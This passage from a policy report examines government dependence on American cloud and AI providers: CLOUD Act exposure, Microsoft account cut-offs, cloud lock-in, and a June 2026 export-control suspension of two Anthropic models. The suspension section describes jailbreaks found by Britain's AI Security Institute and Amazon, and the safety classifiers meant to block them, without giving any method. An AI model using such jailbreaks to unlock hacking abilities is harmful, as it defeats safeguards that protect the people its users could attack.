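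President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance and created a review court, and the European Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield the next year. Philippe Latombe, a French MP, challenged the replacement, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. European bodies can therefore lawfully send personal data to participating American companies, though the arrangement rests partly on Biden's order, which a later president could revoke. Latombe later chaired a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence, which held 45 hearings before it examined its report in July 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026).

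An earlier French inquiry produced the best-known evidence on the CLOUD Act. On 10 June 2025, a Senate commission on public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked him whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He conceded that he could not (PPC Land, *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*), but added that it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

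Carniaux confirmed what the Act already required, and an honest lawyer from Amazon or Google would have had to give the same answer. His testimony is good evidence of what American authorities can demand, but not that they have used this power against a European government.

British public bodies are similarly exposed. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* mapped the email and internet connections of 19 government departments and 10 councils and judged 28 of the 29 to be within reach of American law. However, about two thirds of the 2,823 connections it found led to the government's own infrastructure. The research relied on public internet records, which show which companies handle a department's email but not what those companies could read.

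Departments can ask for stronger protection. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence agreed a £400 million contract with Google for a separate British cloud with controls based in the UK and no reliance on the public internet, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK sovereign cloud push requires hybrid balance*. Other public bodies have much less control. Microsoft would not tell Scottish police forces that use Microsoft 365 which countries held their data, according to Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?*.

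### Two cut-offs

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court over its investigations of Americans and Israelis. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official sanctioned. American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

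Microsoft disputes part of the story. It acknowledged the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official from its services, but its president, Brad Smith, said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. The company also said it had been in contact with the court throughout. These statements leave open whether Microsoft closed the account or the court removed Khan so that its other staff could keep working. Nobody has produced an order from Washington telling Microsoft to close the account, and the sanctions made one unnecessary. It is also unclear how long Khan was without access and whether he ever got it back.

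The court carried on using Microsoft's software for months after one official lost an account. It concluded that it might lose access too, and in the autumn of 2025 it decided to move to openDesk, a set of open-source office programs from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government. Martin Wrigley therefore went further than the evidence when he said in the Commons that Microsoft's systems had been pulled out from under the court.

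On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Four days later Microsoft cut off the email and Teams accounts of Nayara's staff. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the refiner, so Microsoft was apparently applying European rules to a customer in India.

Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for its licences and that European sanctions had no force in India. Microsoft restored the service about a week after withdrawing it, before the court had ruled, and Nayara dropped the case. The lawsuit may have hastened the restoration, but Microsoft was also talking to the European Commission about how to continue the service lawfully.

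A supplier that breaks sanctions risks heavy penalties but loses little by dropping one customer, so it has good reason to stop service first and seek clarification later. The Nayara case also suggests that the danger can come from governments other than Washington. A company that sells everywhere has to obey many governments, and any of them with a large enough market may be able to affect its customers elsewhere. However, both customers lost email, which they could replace in days, and no national government has lost its whole cloud service in this way.

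Microsoft had tried to reassure Europeans in April 2025, shortly before Khan's case became public. It promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, to write this promise into its contracts with European governments, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. These commitments come close to the non-interruption clause that the Tony Blair Institute recommends. A court challenge could give a government more time, but Microsoft would still have to obey the order if it lost.

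### Why so few customers switch

The most thorough evidence on lock-in comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), published at the end of its market investigation that July. The authority measured market shares across the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024:

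| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing, storage and networking | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Tools for building and running applications | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% |

A low switching rate doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too. ITPro's *CMA review reveals conflicting views on UK cloud competition* reports that long-term customers told the CMA they were not very worried about fees or licensing, although they accepted that these might impede a move. The CMA still found obstacles to switching. Cloud companies charged "egress fees" for moving data out, which most affected customers that stored a lot of data relative to their total spending. The companies' services also work differently, so a department that has built its payments system around one company's database may have to rewrite the software and retrain the staff who maintain it to switch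 to another's.

Microsoft has a further advantage because it also sells Windows and Office. The authority found that Microsoft could charge Amazon and Google more for some of this software than it charged its own cloud customers. That makes rival clouds more expensive for anyone whose systems need Microsoft's software, including most of the British government.

The CMA decided that discounts for customers who commit to spending a minimum amount were not harming competition. Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group whose members include Google, sees such deals as part of the problem. In Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold*, she describes departments awarding cloud contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds without competition, then tying themselves in further with spending commitments. Official guidance reserves the procedure they use for small or urgent purchases.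 She puts the cost to buyers, and so to taxpayers, at up to £500 million a year. The CMA's decision uses the same number, but to illustrate what all British customers, public and private, would overpay if prices were 5% too high. If her figure comes from there, it is weak evidence of the cost to taxpayers.

Computer Weekly and the procurement data firm Tussell analysed more than 1,100 organisations and found that 95% of British public bodies bought from large cloud companies in 2023/24, either directly or through resellers. The figure rises to 99% when software that runs on these clouds is included. These percentages measure how widespread the purchases are, not how much each body depends on them, because a council that spent a few thousand pounds counts the same as the Home Office.

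The same analysis put the spending at £9.9 billion, which is almost certainly too high as a measure of cloud services. Most of the money went to resellers such as Capgemini and Softcat, which often sell consultancy as well, and the data do not separate consultancy from cloud services. According to the competition authority, the CMA, all British customters together spent £10.5 billion on cloud infrastructure and application tools in 2024, and the public sector is very unlikely to have accounted for nearly all of that. The CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement* acknowledges that the authority could not measure the public share precisely. The official blog post *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025) gives a figure of more than £1 billion a year.

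Britain got into this position partly by escaping an earlier kind of lock-in. In 2011 ministers set out to reduce the government's reliance on a few outsourcing firms by splitting up large IT contracts. Chad Bond of Zaizi, a smaller supplier that benefited, thinks the policy worked but left departments to coordinate dozens of suppliers without enough engineers or commercial staff. "What we've done is trade one form of lock-in for another," he told Horton for *A Decade After Breaking Up Big IT* (2025). A department short of engineers finds it easier to buy everything from one large cloud provider, even though this will make it harder to switch later.

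### What the regulator did next

The investigators recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have allowed it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 its board chose voluntary commitments instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that both companies agreed to drop the fees British customers pay to move their data out when they switch providers, to lower those fees for customers who use several clouds at once, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that the free transfers also apply to customers leaving a single service.

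British customers might have got some of this anyway. The EU's Data Act abolishes switching fees from 2027, and several of the commitments mirror it, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the abolition of these fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to tackle the way cloud companies bundle their products. They have a point, since free transfers don't help a department that can't afford to rewrite its software. But the fees did matter to customers with large archives, and removing them costs the public nothing.

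When the authority checked progress on 16 October 2026, both companies had dropped the fees and begun connecting their data centres, but it still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems from one to another (Stanciuc (2026), *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the authority has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. In November it was still asking developers how easily they could switch, with answers due on 3 December (EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026)).

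The regulator has been firmer about Microsoft's office software. In October it proposed strategic market status for a group of products including Windows and Office, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft rejects the proposal and says its products are open and work with rivals' products. An early question would be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot, so this part of the cloud dispute is the most likely to affect how departments buy AI.

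### Attempts to leave

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, has gone further than most governments in leaving Microsoft. In 2024 it decided to move about 30,000 office computers to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. By October 2025 it had also moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, containing over 100 million messages and calendar entries, to open-source email.

By the end of that year almost 80% of its workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. The rest still needed Microsoft's programs, mostly because specialised software depended on Word or Excel. The state government expected to save €15 million in licence fees in 2026, more than the one-off cost of €9 million. These figures leave out the time staff lost. Email failures disrupted work during the move, including in the courts, and the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, apologised to employees.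 Opposition politicians questioned how many of the converted workplaces worked properly.

France has had mixed results in replacing Microsoft. The gendarmerie, one of its two national police forces, began replacing Microsoft Office in 2005 and Windows in 2008, and by 2024 about 97% of its roughly 100,000 computers ran Linux, a free operating system. The Health Data Hub, which collects medical records for research, put its platform on Microsoft's cloud in 2019. After Schrems II, the health minister promised to move it within two years, but it was still there in late 2025.

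In April 2026 the French government began a plan to move 2.5 million civil servants from Windows to Linux, according to *Sovereign AI* by the consultancy HFS Research. The minister David Amiel objected to relying on products "whose rules, pricing and risks we do not control". It is too early to judge the results, but Munich's experience is a reason for caution. The city moved about 15,000 computers to Linux over roughly a decade, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows after complaints about compatibility and a change of political leadership.

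A less drastic option is to keep the American software and change who runs it. S3NS, a company set up by the French defence group Thales, offers Google's cloud software on machines that S3NS owns and operates. According to HFS Research, S3NS's licence lets the service continue if the company is cut off from Google. The software would become outdated without Google's updates, but a hospital could keep using it while looking for a replacement.

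Keeping all data and computing in one country carries its own risk. HFS Research reports that an attack hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain in March 2026, and customers whose data had to stay there could not shift their work elsewhere. A state worried about both foreign orders and physical attack would need a second site at home, or an agreement with an ally to host one.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

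Many governments reach AI models through these same clouds, so the legal lessons apply almost unchanged. Encryption helps less, because a model has to work on readable text. A department can encrypt an archive with a key that Amazon never sees, but if officials want a model on someone else's servers to summarize a confidential file, they usually have to let those servers process the contents. The best protection is then a provider that deletes the contents promptly.

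The cut-offs are also a reasonable guide to what could happen with AI. Anthropic similarly withdrew its newest models in June 2026 to satisfy a government. But a frontier model would be harder to replace than email. Email is a mature product with dozens of good suppliers, so Khan could switch to a Swiss provider and Nayara to an Indian one. A ministry that needed a frontier model and lost access to all the American ones would have to use a weaker model.

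In ordinary commercial disputes, a model may be easier to replace than a store of data. The Cabinet Office owns Assist's instructions and library of handbooks, and could use them with another model without moving years of records. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected this to change. If officials come to use whichever assistant already has access to their mail and files, their lock-in to existing suppliers will extend to AI. AI could also weaken lock-in, because coding agents can do some of the rewriting that makes switching clouds expensive. The CMA expects them to reduce that work "at least to a degree".

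A change of AI model is also harder to check than a move of stored data, because a model produces judgments. When Schleswig-Holstein moved its mailboxes, its engineers could check whether each message had arrived intact. A benefits office that changes models will get a different summary of the same claim. Both summaries may be accurate, but one may mention the claimant's illness in the first line and the other in the last. The office can learn whether that affects decisions only by having experienced caseworkers compare the results.

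## The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models for every customer, less than five hours after receiving an order from the US Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Khan and the staff of Nayara had lost only email, but this time the US government had taken one of the most capable AI models away from everyone, including its allies and some of its own agencies.

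### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

Anthropic had already spent two months deciding who could use Mythos, its best model. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 American technology and finance firms in April, and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Foreign governments and businesses wanted early access too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it.

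The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic told the two that the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The firm named in some reports denied having ties to China. The Post reported that the episode still damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released anything more. A foreign organisation that wanted Mythos therefore needed Anthropic's permission and, in practice, the US government's.

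On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. When a request resembles a hacking attempt, the classifiers block it and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable before its release.

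Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that people would find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The British institute had already found one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, wrote on launch day that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

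### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found another jailbreak that week. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon say the subject came up during a White House call about something else. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

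Senior officials met on Friday morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1pm Washington time that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others in a series of calls, but did not agree to withdraw Fable. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21pm. Users lost access by about 10pm.

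### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for an export. He required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026), and warned of civil and criminal penalties.

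American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A French engineer's use of Fable in Boston might therefore count as an export to France, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company therefore shut out everyone to be sure of complying.

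An order based on users' location, or one with a few weeks' notice, might have spared American customers the suspension, but neither would have helped a ministry in London, which would have counted as foreign under any version of the rule.

The legal basis for the letter was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities gave officials some factual grounds for concern, but nobody had used those grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

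Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as exporting it. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A Fable user sees the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail, because the deemed-export rule already exempts the compiled form of ordinary software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

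No court settled the question while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government removed the controls a week later. Four members of Congress from both parties had meanwhile asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's consultation and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for such letters.

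### Two accounts of the same afternoon

Officials gave their side to Politico anonymously. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a republished copy of the story, they say they urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and work with them on a fix. They had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he would not take the model down over a known weakness. Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest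 AI models*.

People close to Anthropic say the government set a deadline, gave no details of the threat and never asked the company to work with officials. They also say Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

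The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day, a claim Anthropic calls "absolutely false". No record of the calls is public, so outsiders can't judge who was being reasonable. Both sides agree that officials wanted Fable withdrawn that afternoon and that Amodei would not promise it. A 90-minute deadline and a long effort at persuasion could both have happened, because nearly three hours passed between the deadline and the letter's arrival.

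The evidence about the jailbreak itself is better. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws Fable had found, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also says testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre found both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extremely strong. Officials made a much more serious claim to Fox Business, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, but the government has published nothing to support it.

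The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on what Amazon's report showed. But much of it comes from Anthropic, which had a model to sell and was preparing to sell shares, and the government may have secret evidence. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The British institute's quick success also gave officials reason to expect worse jailbreaks. A report that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method is unproven. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

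Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic in particular or were simply extreme about national security. The company had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the two disputes were separate.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a lower profile to reduce friction.

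On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an approved list, while Fable stayed offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

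The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the administration's request, OpenAI released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step. OpenAI was on better terms with the White House than Anthropic was, so its treatment is some evidence for Sacks's view that officials were not just punishing a company they disliked. For governments that buy these models, a request could have much the same effect as an order. A ministry outside the group had to wait, and there was no export control letter to challenge in court.

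Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

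| Model | 9–12 June | 13–25 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public, worldwide | No customers | No customers | Public, worldwide |
| Mythos 5 | Selected Glasswing partners | No customers | Approved American organisations | Restored; position of foreign partners unclear |
| Opus 4.8 and other Claude models | Available | Available | Available | Available |

Foreign users of Mythos 5 may still have lacked access after the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Glasswing's international partners, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them. The next day it announced that access to both models was back, but did not mention those partners.

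### Which public bodies lost something

The best-documented interruption was at the US National Security Agency, where some analysts lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). TechSpot reports that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had agreed terms for Mythos 5 only days earlier, so it probably lost access before it had begun using the model.

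Claims about everyday public services are harder to confirm, because none of the accounts cited here names a hospital, court or benefits office that had to suspend a service. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but he named none, and Fable had been on sale for three days. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that government projects stopped all over the world but does not identify one.

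One likely reason is that most officials were using older models. The Cabinet Office's Assist ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the department last described it, and if it still did in June, its press officers would not have noticed the suspension. Greenberg Traurig warned that the disruption might matter most to companies whose systems adopt the latest model automatically. A department that spends months testing each version before using it was protected because it had not yet adopted the new ones. The case is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that caseworkers had relied on for a year.

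Security teams had more to lose from the suspension. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the industry. More than 100 senior American and allied security experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

### How allies reacted

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying for British access. The Next Web reports that a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Britain had no right to keep using Fable, even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test it. The institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to see both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

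The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met that week in Évian, France, where Trump and Amodei attended the same roundtable. Observers expected the ban to come up, but RUSI, a London defence think tank, says in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the leaders did not discuss it and that the meeting settled nothing. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called at a working lunch for an American-led coalition of countries with common safety rules and agreed access to advanced models.

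Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but he thought countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify afterwards. Emmanuel Macron promoted joint work on AI between France and India. Some members of the European Parliament were angrier, and the French member Christophe Grudler accused the United States of holding a "kill-switch" over essential technology. The British committee expressed the same alarm throughout its July report.

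Alex Stamos, security chief at the American company Corridor, told The Verge that firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign companies offering open-weight models. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable does. If these accounts are right, the suspension encouraged customers to find alternatives that American export controls can't reach, which in Emerson's terms reduces Washington's power over them.

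### American policy since July

The government dropped its controls on Anthropic's models but kept influence over who gets the newest ones. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could have early access to frontier models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true if companies find official requests hard to refuse. In July, Kessler gave them a reason to comply when he told Congress that his bureau still had "tools at our disposal" if developers did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.

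Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July what that process would involve, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. In August the administration reportedly exempted American companies' open-weight models and had no plans to publish the framework (Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption makes these models a somewhat safer choice for a foreign government. Closed models are harder to plan around because allies cannot read the unpublished criteria that might delay their access.

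Britain's early access also became less certain. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Nobody has confirmed why, so it is unclear whether the company made the decision alone.

The clearest new rule, which the Commerce Department issued in November, controls remote access to advanced chips and servers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It covers data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's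 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Brazilian ministry may therefore find it easier to rent chips from an American company's local data centre than to import its own. Renting would get round a shortage of chips but leave the ministry dependent on an American supplier.

None of this establishes when a friendly government may use an American model. As of early December, the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a general rule on foreign access to models or promised to warn allies before another order like the one in June.

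### A cut-off without a demand

The order took only a letter signed by one cabinet secretary. No judge or other department had to approve it, and Anthropic carried it out the same evening. Anthropic could negotiate and its customers could sue, but allied governments had no formal way to appeal and could only make requests, as Britain did. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that Washington has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it. The title of Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) suggests that he wants measures short of a complete shutdown.

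There is no sign that the administration was trying to coerce its allies. Coercing Britain would have meant demanding something from it, and no account of the talks mentions a demand. When Britain asked for an exemption, the administration reportedly refused rather than setting conditions. The suspension also hurt American customers and parts of the NSA, and it undercut the administration's programme for selling AI to friendly countries, a conflict described in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. RUSI does write of economic coercion, but it means pressure on American companies.

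A later administration could still send the same kind of letter to pressure an ally. It could cite national security as Lutnick did, and the ally would have no formal right to see the evidence.

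## How hard it is to change model provider

A department that can replace an AI model within a week has little to fear from a threat to withdraw it. Its ability to switch that quickly depends largely on its switching cost, the one-off expense of moving work from one supplier to another, including retesting and retraining.

Language models look easy to replace because the leading providers all sell much the same service, in which a program sends text to a model and gets text back. Assist, the Cabinet Office's chatbot for press officers, uses Claude through an Amazon service that offers several companies' models, so its engineers could probably connect it to a different model within days. OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models, gives software developers one connection to hundreds of models and lets them name a substitute for when their first choice fails.

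People switch easily between chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that 82.4% had used two or more models in the past six months. The paper takes this as a sign of low switching costs, which is fair for individuals, though its respondents were unusually comfortable with technology. Switching is harder for a department that has organised its work around one model for two years, because it has to rebuild what depends on that model.

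### What a department has to rebuild

Developers adjust a tool's standing instructions, or prompts, by trial and error until a particular model behaves well. Two experiments tested how such prompts work on other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that, on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, a prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimised for another model improved puzzle-solving in 31 of 49 pairings of models and worsened it in 16.

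A department could therefore start with its old prompts without expecting a severe drop in average performance, but some individual answers could still change. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the borrowed prompts changed roughly one answer in ten. That would matter little in a press release, but in a benefits office each changed answer could concern a different claimant.

AI agents are harder to move to a new provider than prompts are. An agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as finding a claimant's file, checking it against the rules and drafting a letter. Someone has to connect it to each system it uses and give it permission to enter. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, counts these connections and permissions among the main costs of leaving a provider, along with links to other software and tests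 designed around one model's behaviour.

British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and disabilities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased. A department that had tested Claude's summaries for bias would have to repeat the tests if it switched to GPT, because the results might not hold for the new model. For benefits or asylum work, this would take up caseworkers' time.

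The department will have to do some of this work even if it keeps the same supplier, because providers retire old versions and the replacements also behave differently. Customers seem to put it off. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that older versions of open-weight models stayed in use after newer ones came out.

Stored conversations are a smaller obstacle to changing provider than they may seem. A provider can keep a processed copy of a long conversation so that the model doesn't have to reread it for each new question. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on a laptop chip and found that this made a follow-up question about 237 times cheaper when the conversation was 65,536 tokens long (tokens are word fragments, the unit by which providers charge).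 A new provider has no such copy, so its model must read the whole conversation once. At Fable 5's July 2026 list price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost about 66 cents, or under $7,000 for ten thousand such conversations. Exporting the conversations in a usable form is likely to be more trouble, and Taboga notes that any personal settings the old provider built from them are not easy to transfer.

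Staff also have to relearn where a model tends to go wrong. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worries that just after a change, people may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

An assistant that comes with office software is even harder to replace. Copilot is already built into the software officials use for documents and email, while a rival would need access to the same files, a security review and its own budget. A department would also need staff who can compare the two. If its own engineers have left, the current supplier may be the only one who understands how the tool works.

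### What customers do in practice

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements. It studies software that calls models automatically, using records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and one worked at both Amazon and a university.

In any month, slightly more than half of the firms on Azure used a single model. The share using several doubled from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms with several models still sent over 90% of their work to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Even these figures may overstate how many firms had an alternative provider, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI.

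None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Much of this turnover came from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while the main rival models from OpenAI and Google lost very little.

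Lower prices have not been enough to move most of OpenRouter's traffic to open-weight models. These models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of traffic fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. The difficulty of switching could explain this, but so could worse support, doubts about privacy or differences in quality that the tests miss.

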